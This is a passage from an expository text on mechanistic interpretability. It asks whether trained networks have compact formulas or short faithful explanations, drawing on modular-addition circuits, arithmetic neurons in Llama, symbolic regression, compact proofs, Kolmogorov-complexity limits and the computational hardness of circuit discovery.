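Queloz and Beckmann think it is a mistake to look for a single correct explanation. They call language models polyphonic, meaning that an output comes from many parallel mechanisms, some sound and some superficial, which can reinforce, replace or overpower one another. Several combinations of mechanisms may each be enough for a task, and none may be essential. On this view, when a search turns up several explanations, they describe mechanisms that are really there.

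They contrast this with people, who can usually recognise a disease if they can explain it, so we treat both abilities as signs of one understanding. In a model, separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the diagnosis, in which case success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

The toy network is polyphonic in a small way, because h1 responds to good evidence and h2 to the choice of scanner. The medical model was also polyphonic, since it had both a correct direct link to HIV and a medically wrong chain. Chen's circuits are weaker evidence for the thesis than they seem, because the thesis concerns mechanisms at work in the intact model, and Chen and colleagues tested each circuit with the rest of the model switched off. Tracing an answer and then suppressing one route at a time would be a more direct test.

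### When a second explanation does harm

In everyday life, we accept that an event can have several true causal explanations. If a car skids off a road, one investigator may blame the ice and another the worn tyres. Both can be right, and a fuller report would mention both. Méloux and colleagues mention a more extreme case from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations of a network predicted the same effects for every possible change to it, a doctor or an engineer would lose nothing by picking either.

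If two explanations of a network predict different results from the same change, at most one can be right about it, and researchers can make the change to check. The two XOR algorithms passed every test that Méloux and colleagues ran, but the network was unusually small and the testing unusually thorough. Researchers have tested most published explanations of large models far less, so a rival explanation may remain only because nobody has yet tried to rule it out.

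Treating one sufficient explanation as complete can lead to serious errors. Suppose a hospital tests the toy network only on patients who have all three findings or none. A circuit containing only h1 gives the right output every time, and so does one containing only h2. The manufacturer could publish the first circuit and say that the network diagnoses pneumonia from a fever and an opacity. An inspector who checked that circuit on the hospital's cases would find no fault, even though the network also responds to the scanner.

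Having several true explanations is therefore harmless when people use them to say what can produce an output, but it is a serious defect when someone uses one of them to rule out a cause, as people often need to. The doctor wants to know that the diagnosis does not depend on the scanner, and someone refused a phone contract may want to know that the refusal had nothing to do with their address. The EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but a company with twenty working circuits could report the most flattering one.

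Researchers would do better to search deliberately for rival explanations, as Chen and colleagues did by penalizing overlap, and then run the whole network on cases where the rivals disagree. For the toy network, one patient with an opacity and a portable scan but no fever would be enough, because the h1 circuit outputs "no pneumonia" for that patient and the whole network outputs "pneumonia".

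## Can a trained network be rewritten as a short formula?

A circuit that accounts for only some patients can leave a fault undetected, as the h1 circuit did with the scanner. A formula for the whole network would cover every patient, and a doctor could work out the output for a new patient with pencil and paper. People who want such a formula often ask for a "closed form", but whether one exists depends partly on which functions people have agreed to name.

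### Closed form and compact form

An expression is in closed form if it is finite and contains only operations and functions from an agreed stock. The usual stock is the elementary functions: arithmetic, powers and roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions such as sine and cosine. The area under the curve t² from 0 to x has a closed form, x³/3. The area under exp(−t²), the bell curve of statistics, has none, and mathematicians have proved that no finite combination of elementary functions gives it. Because this area comes up so often, they gave it a name:

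```
erf(x) = (2/√π) × ∫ exp(−t²) dt,   t from 0 to x
```

Adding erf to the list of allowed functions gives the area under e^(−t²) from 0 to x a closed form, (√π/2)·erf(x). People can then compute the area with existing software and use the known properties of erf, although the area itself is unchanged.

By this definition, a trained network already has a closed form. The toy network's is

```
score = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) − 1
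```

A large model's formula is the same sort of expression with billions of numbers in it, but people who ask for a formula want a compact one. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) suggests that a readable equation needs familiar building blocks, not too many of them, and a context that gives it meaning. The central equation of particle physics fits on a coffee mug, but only because each symbol stands for a collection of more complicated objects, which a reader has to learn before understanding the equation.

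### Two short formulas for the toy network

For the patient with a fever, an opacity and a portable scan, both neurons fire, so we can drop the "max" from each term and add up what is left. We can do the same for every other combination of firing neurons.

| Neurons that fire | Score |
|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2·x1 + 4·x2 + 2·x3 − 5 |
| h1 only | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3 |
| h2 only | 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 3 |
| Neither | −1 |

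The top row is exact around our patient, and shows that the opacity counts twice as much as the fever or the scanner, but it is unreliable further away. Suppose the opacity could be faint, with a value of 0.7, and the patient has a fever but no portable scan. Only h1 fires, so the true score is 0.4 and the output is "pneumonia". The top row would give −0.2 and the opposite diagnosis.

If every input is 0 or 1, the rule "opacity and (fever or portable scan)" covers all eight patients. A doctor who reads it can see the shortcut, in which using a portable X-ray machine can take the place of a fever. The rule does not describe the network's internal steps, as the swap test showed.

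### Too many exact formulas

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that any network built from ReLU neurons has an equivalent of the table of four formulas. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero (off) or passes on its sum unchanged (on). Once we know which neurons are on, the only remaining operations are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs that switch on the same neurons form a region with flat sides, and one formula is exact throughout it. Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, runs the network on an example, notes which neurons are on and multiplies out the weights to get the formula.

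The difficulty is the number of regions. Each neuron can be on or off, so 22 neurons allow up to 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. Far fewer occur in practice, because the states of later neurons depend heavily on those of earlier ones.

| Task | Neurons in hidden layers | Possible combinations | Combinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting points on a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 |
| Ankle boots or bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 |
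| Coats or pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 |

Even 78 formulas are too many to help. Each image of a boot or bag has 784 pixels, so the 78 weighted sums contain about 61,000 coefficients. This makes the exact rewriting roughly ten times as long as the network, which has about 6,300 weights and constants. The formula can also change abruptly between similar images, since an image and its nearest neighbour had identical formulas only about half the time.

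The easier task, distinguishing boots from bags, did not need a network, since a single weighted sum was 99.7 per cent accurate, against 99.9 per cent for the network. The gap was wider for coats and pullovers, at 83.9 per cent against 86.8. When Chu and colleagues retrained the boots-and-bags network with constraints that favour few and positive weights, the number of formulas fell from 78 to 3 with no loss of accuracy. For coats and pullovers, it fell only from 23 to 18.

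OpenBox does not apply directly to current language models. Neurons in Llama and Qwen3-32B multiply two weighted sums, so these models have no input regions where a weighted sum gives the exact output.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known success in finding a compact formula comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network, with one attention layer and 512 neurons, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

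The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those within about 1,400 passes through the data, but gave mostly wrong answers to the other pairs until around the 10,000th pass, after which it got nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network's score for each candidate answer c is close to

```
score(c) = Σ α_k · cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 ),   k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
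```

where the five numbers α_k set the strength of each wave.

A smaller case shows why this works. To add 3 and 4 modulo 5, we place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Then 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. To score a candidate answer, we take the cosine of the angle between it and this position.

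| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(72° × (3 + 4 − c)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle and combines them using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the one next to it scores 0.998. A little noise could reverse their order. A higher frequency k puts consecutive numbers k places apart, but brings other numbers close together. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. Combining several frequencies solves the problem, because a wrong answer rarely scores close to 1 at all of them. The table uses three of the network's five frequencies and weights them equally.

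| Frequency k | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 3 | −0.41 | 1.30 |

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. With only five adjustable numbers, the formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the variation the formula leaves out is mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output noticeably worsened its performance, while removing everything except those frequencies improved it.

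The formula also stays short as the task grows. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their inequality, with four randomly chosen frequencies and a modulus of 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. Eight frequencies are enough for the same guarantee with a modulus of 12,769, which has 163 million input pairs.

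An even shorter formula, "(a + b) mod 113", gives the right answers, and the researchers knew it before training began. The cosines are useful because they describe how the network gets those answers, and so can be used to predict what will happen when someone edits the network. Nobody has a comparable formula for diagnosing pneumonia, so researchers would have to find a compact formula for a diagnosis network without already knowing one for the right answers.

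### How the neurons do the trigonometry

Nanda's account describes the inputs and outputs of the 512 neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that step for a closely related network that adds modulo 59.

This network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at an angle θ, so the neurons have to double θ to get the angle of the sum. If γ is the angle of a candidate answer, they do this by approximating an area:

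```
∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2θ − γ),   φ from −π to π
```

Each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, at its own value of φ, and the output adds these areas to approximate an integral. That single integral explains all the neurons, even though labeling each one separately would be hopeless.

Averaging fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates with weaker waves at twice each main frequency.

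Researchers call the method that adds angles the "clock" and the method that averages points the "pizza". McCracken and colleagues argue that they are two versions of one algorithm, though some took them to be different algorithms. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that look alike at its frequency, and only the right answer is in all the sets. Similarly, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. The difference between clock and pizza doesn't matter for explaining why the network succeeds, but it does for predicting which pairs are hardest, since only the pizza has trouble with opposite points.

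### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Those networks did only modular addition. Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, but the earlier example of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*) shows that part of what they do can still have a compact description.

In the earlier example, the model added in the ordinary way and then converted the sum to a month, rather than using a circle of 12 as Nanda's network used a circle of 113 for 113 numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, such transfers produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never produced a month.

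The experiment also located a fault in the model, which gets many questions about longer periods wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of the transfers from questions it had got wrong, the copied state still gave the right sum, which is 30 for the October question. So when the model answers wrongly, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which an engineer could not have learned from the formula "(a + b) mod 12" or from a list of wrong answers.

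The 28 neurons fall into groups whose responses repeat each time the sum rises by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds alike to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it tracks the last digit. Neurons with a period of 2 separate odd sums from even ones. Setting all 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting the rest of the layer to zero, more than 99 per cent of its neurons, cut accuracy only to 86 per cent.

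The description is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. They also suspect they missed some neurons with long periods, because the remaining errors mostly involved two large numbers. They could steer the model to a different sum only by making these waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer.

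### Formulas and bags of heuristics

Other researchers have described arithmetic in language models as much less tidy. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues called it a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the preeclampsia case, found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path computed the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two together gave 95.

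Arora and colleagues looked for such patterns in the neurons of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 addition problems. They found a neuron in layer 21 that tracks the last digit of the sum and another that tracks whether the sum is odd or even. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that three Llama models use a shared arithmetic circuit for symbols, computer code and word problems. The models could still do the arithmetic when only that circuit was kept, and lost the ability when it was removed.

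These findings fit the 28 neurons better than the word "heuristics" suggests. Waves with periods of 10 and 2 would represent "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is odd", respectively. If a set of rules shares a pattern, it can be rewritten compactly by stating the pattern once and listing the periods. If each rule covers its own irregular collection of cases, the only complete description is the full list of rules. Arithmetic is an especially favourable subject for compact rewriting because numbers repeat so regularly. Diseases don't, so a network's rules for recognising them may have much less in common.

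A model that relies on a bag of heuristics isn't necessarily poorly designed. Queloz and Beckmann, drawing on an essay by Jacob Andreas, point out that a language model could not do much in one pass through its layers without some quick rules of thumb. But a model that combines many heuristics is harder to summarise than one that applies a single method throughout.

### Searching for a formula

Nanda and Yip found their formulas by studying weights, which took a lot of work. Symbolic regression automates the search. A program generates formulas from a chosen set of operations, keeps those that best match the network, and repeatedly alters and recombines them.

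In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues had an early success in extracting short formulas from trained networks. They trained networks on simulations of interacting particles, allowed only a few numbers to pass between particles, and fitted formulas to those numbers. This recovered the known force laws. From a simulation of dark matter they got a new formula, which did better than the original network on data unlike what the network was trained on.

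A classifier is harder to convert into a formula because it learns only which side of a boundary each case falls on. A classifier that tells whether a point lies inside the ellipse x1² + 2·x2² = 1 might use x1² + 2·x2² as its internal score, or the cube of that expression, or any other function that increases with it. Wetzel noticed that all these functions increase fastest in the same direction at any point, so he searched for a formula that matches those directions and ignores the size of the score.

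He tried this on six networks with two to six inputs, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and the exponential function. He counts four exact recoveries and two good approximations. One of the approximations, which he describes as a failure to learn the division, seems better than he says. The true rule was that x1·x2 divided by a sum of squares exceeds 1, and the search returned x1·x2 minus the same sum of squares. The quotient exceeds 1 exactly when the difference exceeds 0, so with a threshold of zero, the two formulas classify every case identically.

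A more serious weakness is that the search returns a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and someone has to choose one. Wetzel knew the correct formula in each of his six experiments. It was usually the one where a small increase in length gave the largest gain in accuracy, but in one experiment it did not stand out this way, and someone who didn't already know it would have had little reason to choose it. All six tasks were also designed to have a short formula. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and there may be no short formula in terms of pixels.

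Another approach is to build networks that are easier to convert into formulas. In Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced in 2024, each connection has its own adjustable curve and the neurons only add their inputs. After training, a person can look at each curve and replace one that resembles a sine wave with an actual sine. The networks are named after a theorem that one can build any continuous function of several inputs, over a limited range, from addition and continuous functions of one input. The theorem doesn't guarantee a readable formula, because it allows curves so jagged that no familiar function resembles them. One could name each of those curves, as mathematicians did with erf, but the names wouldn't help other people understand the formula.

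### Proofs as a test of understanding

People often want a formula to be sure what a network will do in cases nobody has tried. A proof can give them that assurance without a formula for the whole network. To show that the toy network never outputs "pneumonia" for a clear X-ray, we could run it on all four patients without an opacity. We could also prove it from the weights. When x2 is 0, the sums inside h1 and h2 are x1 − 1 and x3 − 1, which are never above 0, so neither neuron fires and the score is −1. This proof is shorter than the four calculations, and it still works if fever can take any value between 0 and 1.

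Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a measure of understanding. The better we understand a network, the less work it should take to prove that it performs well. They trained 151 small networks, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

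They then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2 million | 70.2% |

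The explanation greatly reduces the work but weakens the guarantee, even though the networks get 99.9 per cent right. The attention pattern is not perfectly regular, and a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Each omission is small, but the network multiplies several tables of weights together, and if all the omissions reinforced one another, the total error would be orders of magnitude larger than it is. Some of the proofs that approximated more of the network in this way guaranteed almost nothing.

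The same measure can help choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn operations such as combining two shuffles into one. An earlier explanation of these networks gave no useful guarantee when the researchers turned it into a proof. A more detailed explanation gave a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). Yip's account of the rectangles also passed a test of this kind, because it gave a useful upper limit on the neurons' error without the need to run them on every pair of numbers.

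Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The method gives useful guarantees for single layers of neurons, but not yet for a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, because features interact. A proof can be shorter if it treats each neuron as responding to one feature at a time, but on average the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of the total input from features to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for interactions raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activations. Raising it further made the reconstruction worse.

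Gross and colleagues suspect that the problem of leftover errors will persist. In a real network these small errors mostly don't accumulate. One can confirm this by multiplying out all the weights, but there may often be no short explanation for it.

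## Are some learned systems too complex for any short explanation?

Gross and colleagues could not briefly explain why the small errors in their networks mostly do not add up. There may be a short explanation that nobody has found, or there may be none. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording argued that networks that deal with the everyday world probably have no short explanation.

### Rules that never run out

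Lillicrap and Kording's contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go depends on how much each extra rule helps. After three rules for tic-tac-toe, a fourth adds nothing, but Go players never reach a point where another rule wouldn't help. They put the number of reasonably likely Go games at about 10^1,600 (800 moves with 100 options each). A fact that rules out half of those games still leaves about 10^1,600.

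They expect a network with human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of what it has to learn is specific details about the world. They cite estimates that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and store more than a megabyte of information about their own language, about as much as the text of a 170,000-word book. A more compact system that left out most of this information would perform worse, so it would not describe the same ability.

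A whole network may be too complex for any short explanation, but individual answers may still have one. A telephone directory has no short description, because people's names do not determine their numbers, yet one line can explain why it gives a particular number for a particular name. A network full of unrelated facts could be just as easy to explain one answer at a time if each answer used only a few of those facts, but not if every answer combined thousands of them.

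### Counting the explanations

Mathematicians measure this kind of length with Kolmogorov complexity. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines the complexity of a function as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, since a translator between languages adds a fixed number of bits.

Almost all functions are complex by this measure, because short programs are scarce. Suppose a network answers yes or no after receiving ten yes/no findings about a patient. The findings can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible functions. Only 2^501 − 1 programs have 500 bits (about 70 characters of plain text) or fewer. Even if each computed a different function, they would cover less than one function in 10^157. Programs of up to 1,000 bits, nearly as long as the full list of 1,024 answers,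 would cover fewer than one in eight million.

But a trained network is not a random choice from these functions. If the answers were random, learning 900 of them would not help predict the other 124, and a network would get about half of those wrong. A network that does well on new patients must have picked up some regularity, and a regularity lets a program be shorter than the list. The counting argument proves that unexplainable functions exist, but it doesn't show whether training ever produces one.

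### Short descriptions that explain nothing

There is also an upper limit on a network's complexity. If a training run is repeatable, anyone can rebuild the network from the code, the data and the random seed that set the initial weights:

```
complexity of the network ≤ code + data + seed + constant
```

This limit is useless for the breast-density network, because 41,479 mammograms take up far more space than its weights. It is surprisingly low for AlphaGo Zero, the Go system DeepMind built in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, without human games, so its own code generated its data. The code and a random seed are therefore a complete description of its weights. Perfect play has an even shorter description, which is to work out every possible continuation and choose the best move. Go is therefore simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but no player could finish that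 search, and nobody has a short set of rules that would be feasible to apply.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it counts a recipe for training a network as a description of the network, even though a patient can't learn from the recipe why the network output "pneumonia". Lillicrap and Kording's contrast is therefore about short descriptions that someone can use.

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns running time instead. Some processes, he argued in *A New Kind of Science* in 2002, have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out every step. His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with a single 1 in a row of 0s and calculates each new row from the previous one:

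```
new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The rule for the Rule 30 cellular automaton fits on one line, but the middle column of its output (1, 1, 0, 1 and so on) looks random. Wolfram conjectured that any method of computing an entry in that column takes work that grows with the number of rows. A system can have a short description but no quick way to calculate what it does, or the reverse.

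| System | Short description? | Quick to work out an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Toy diagnosis network | Yes | Yes |
| Random list of 1,024 answers | No | Yes, by looking it up |
| Billionth row of Rule 30 | Yes | No, if Wolfram is right |
| Perfect play at Go | Yes | Not by any known method |

In a 2024 essay, Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning. He compared training to building a wall from stones of odd shapes, because it fits together pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job, and he saw no reason to expect a readable mechanism. This may describe some networks, but the one that adds numbers on a circle has a mechanism people can read. A trained image network also reaches a diagnosis after a fixed number of layers rather than a billion steps, usually in well under a second, so predicting its answer is easy. Irreducibility is a better reason to doubt that anyone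 can predict what a training run will produce without carrying it out.

### How wrong a simpler explanation has to be

Rao proves that any explanation much simpler than a network must give a different output from the network for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the network could not be more complex than its explanation.

A short explanation may be useful even if it is wrong for a few inputs. Suppose a network uses 30 yes/no findings, which allow about 1.07 billion possible patients. It follows the toy network's rule (an opacity, with a fever or a portable scan) except for 1,000 patients scattered at random, for whom it gives the opposite answer. Specifying those 1,000 takes about 21,000 bits, so no program much shorter than that can reproduce the network exactly. Yet the one-line rule is wrong for fewer than one possible patient in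 a million. A doctor would find it useful unless the exceptions were common among the patients the hospital actually sees.

The error can also be tiny. Rao's lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a network reports probabilities to three decimal places, an explanation that is never wrong by more than 0.001 would be consistent with the theorem.

Another of Rao's theorems addresses how often explanations fail, but only for random yes/no functions. It states that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers must be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. That can't be right over the whole range Rao gives. For a long random list, one could store 90 per cent of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong for only about 5 per cent of inputs. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the list's length, which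 is roughly 170 bits for ten findings. The result is strong within that range, but it still concerns random functions, which no network could have learned from examples.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. One can describe such a function by cutting the input space into small cubes and listing one value for each. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes no faster than the inputs do, and we accept errors up to 0.1. A function of three inputs then needs 729 cubes, and a function of an image's 784 pixels needs more than 10^1,682. But this is the length of one very wasteful description, and some smooth functions of 784 pixels, such as average brightness, have much shorter ones.

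Rao concludes from results like these that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The conclusion follows for any network too complex to describe briefly if "negligible" means "never wrong". But if it means "rarely wrong", the one-in-a-million example is a counterexample to any general rule of this kind.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured how much of the input is needed to determine exactly what a real classifier of handwritten digits will answer. The classifier sees each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every answer on 510 test images, but 15 are needed for all 4.3 billion possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of images that differ only in that block and get different answers. Most of the possible images look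 nothing like a digit, so a user who cares only about digits can reasonably ignore four more blocks than a user who has to worry about deliberate tampering.

### An inequality about faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI is good, the explanation is short enough for people to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. They count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate every probability the AI assigns, to any desired precision.

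For an input x and an output y, the theorem is

```
−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1)  ≥  C(y|x) + c
```

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to y, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the maximum number of bits per character. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is negative in the proof, which weakens the bound. When averaged over many cases, the first term becomes the logarithm of perplexity, a standard score for language models in which lower is better.

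The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation and a suitable code for y can reconstruct the output. The explanation gives the AI's probabilities for this input, and a standard code can then specify y in about −log Q(y|x) bits, since likely outputs get short codes. (The 2·log term counts the bits that mark where the explanation ends.) Together, the explanation and the code are a program that produces y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If y has a complexity of 5,000 bits and the AI gave it a probability of 2^−1,000, the explanation needs about 4,000 bits, or 570 characters.

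Now suppose the output is one diagnosis from a list of 20. A program can contain the diagnosis's position in the list, which takes log2(20) = 4.3 bits, so C(y|x) is at most 4.3 plus a constant. The theorem then requires an explanation of only about four bits, less than a single letter, and the constants may remove even that requirement. A list of the 20 diagnoses with their probabilities is short and would count as completely faithful, but it doesn't explain why pneumonia came first.

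Longer outputs raise the limit, but never beyond their own length, because a program can always contain the output word for word. For a 300-word letter, the theorem cannot require an explanation much longer than the letter. It can require much longer explanations for images, where an output can run to millions of bits. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole AI must be at least about as long as the explanation of any one answer. For a diagnosis network, this minimum is still only a few bits.

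The same reasoning gives a more useful limit if we treat a million patients as one input and their million diagnoses as one output. The complexity of the output could then be as high as 4.3 million bits. If it were 1.5 million, and the AI's imperfect predictions accounted for half a bit per patient, a complete explanation of the AI would need about a million bits. That is some 25,000 words, the length of a short textbook, which a doctor could read in an afternoon or two.

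Nobody knows the real figure, and Suzuki and Wang admit that there is little hope of computing it. They also accept that if a short program did a task well, the conflict would disappear for that task. They don't expect this to happen with language, because nobody could generate good text before large models existed. Geoffrey Hinton made the same point about images in a 2018 interview with *Wired*, saying that if there were simple rules for telling whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. Decades of failure by capable programmers are fair evidence that no rule of a page or two exists, but weaker evidence against a rule of 25,000 words, which few people would have tried to write by hand.

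Suzuki and Wang also allow the output to include the network's internal activations. The theorem would then require much longer explanations, but of a kind that few people want. For example, a patient who finds a printout of every activation unhelpful is not asking for a text from which to reconstruct the printout. Suzuki and Wang leave mostly faithful explanations to future work.

### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

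A short explanation could also exist but be too hard to find. A network with 100 neurons has 2^100 possible circuits, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Computer scientists ask whether a faster method can always avoid such a search.

For several kinds of short explanation, there is probably no method that can find one quickly in every case. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. They prove that it is NP-complete to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's answer for a single input. This means no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless many other famously hard problems also have fast solutions. Finding a small circuit that works for every input is harder still, because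 even checking a proposed circuit may be difficult. Finding small circuits remains hard if the network has few layers, or if we settle for a circuit that is only approximately the smallest.

The number of layers does matter for some other questions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reports that the deeper a network is, the harder it is to find the smallest change to an input that flips the network's answer.

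One option is to accept a weaker kind of circuit. Adolfi and colleagues found a fast method for finding circuits in which at least one known neuron is essential, even if many others are superfluous. They suspect that popular circuit-finding tools often return such circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of how many superfluous units these circuits can contain. Their toy network has two inputs and six units. Unit 1 outputs x2, units 2 and 3 each output x1, units 4 and 5 each compute x1 XOR x2, and unit 6 is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six units, which always equals x2.

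| What we require of the circuit | A circuit that passes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Removing some one unit breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Removing any one unit breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Removing any group of units breaks it | 2, 4 | 2 |
| No smaller circuit works | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who stopped at the second row would have tested every unit, found each one essential, and published an explanation three times as long as necessary. The number of tests needed to guarantee the first row grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, while the number needed for the second row can grow with the square of the size.

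These hardness results are about the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Finding a small circuit for one input can be translated into a well-studied logic problem, and existing software solves many large problems of that type, though without any guarantee. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in several image models using software that proves facts about networks. It proved that each circuit stays close to the full model throughout a region of inputs, rather than only on tested examples. Circuits found by sampling could lose that agreement after a tiny change to the input.

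Simas's digit classifier is a similar example. Checking whether an arbitrary program needs a given input is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. But the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the possible images into boxes that each get a single answer, so Simas could compare the boxes instead of checking 4.3 billion images.

### How far real networks compress

Engineers compress trained networks, mostly so that they take less memory and computation to run. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues shrank AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without losing accuracy. They deleted the weights that mattered least (pruning), made the rest share a small set of values (quantisation) and stored the result in an efficient code. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks for ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, did not easily compress below about 100,000 adjustable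 numbers.

Some simpler networks have much shorter descriptions. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained a network with 199,210 weights to read handwritten digits, but allowed the weights to vary in only 750 randomly chosen directions. It still reached 90 per cent of the ordinary network's accuracy. A random seed and 750 numbers describe that network completely and would fit on a sheet or two of paper, but nobody could learn how it recognises a 7 by reading them.

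Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and can produce something more readable, such as a tree of yes/no decisions. Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried this in 2017 on handwritten digits. Their tree got 96.8 per cent of test images right, against 99.2 per cent for the network, so it made about four times as many mistakes. Each decision in the tree also depended on a weighted sum of all the pixels, which is much more complicated than a rule such as "a 7 has a bar across the top".

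Language models remain enormous after compression. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person who read day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights, stored at four bits each, would take seven years to read. Engineers would have to shrink it by a further factor of about a million to fit it on one page of text, but pruning and quantisation together usually achieve a factor of tens at best.

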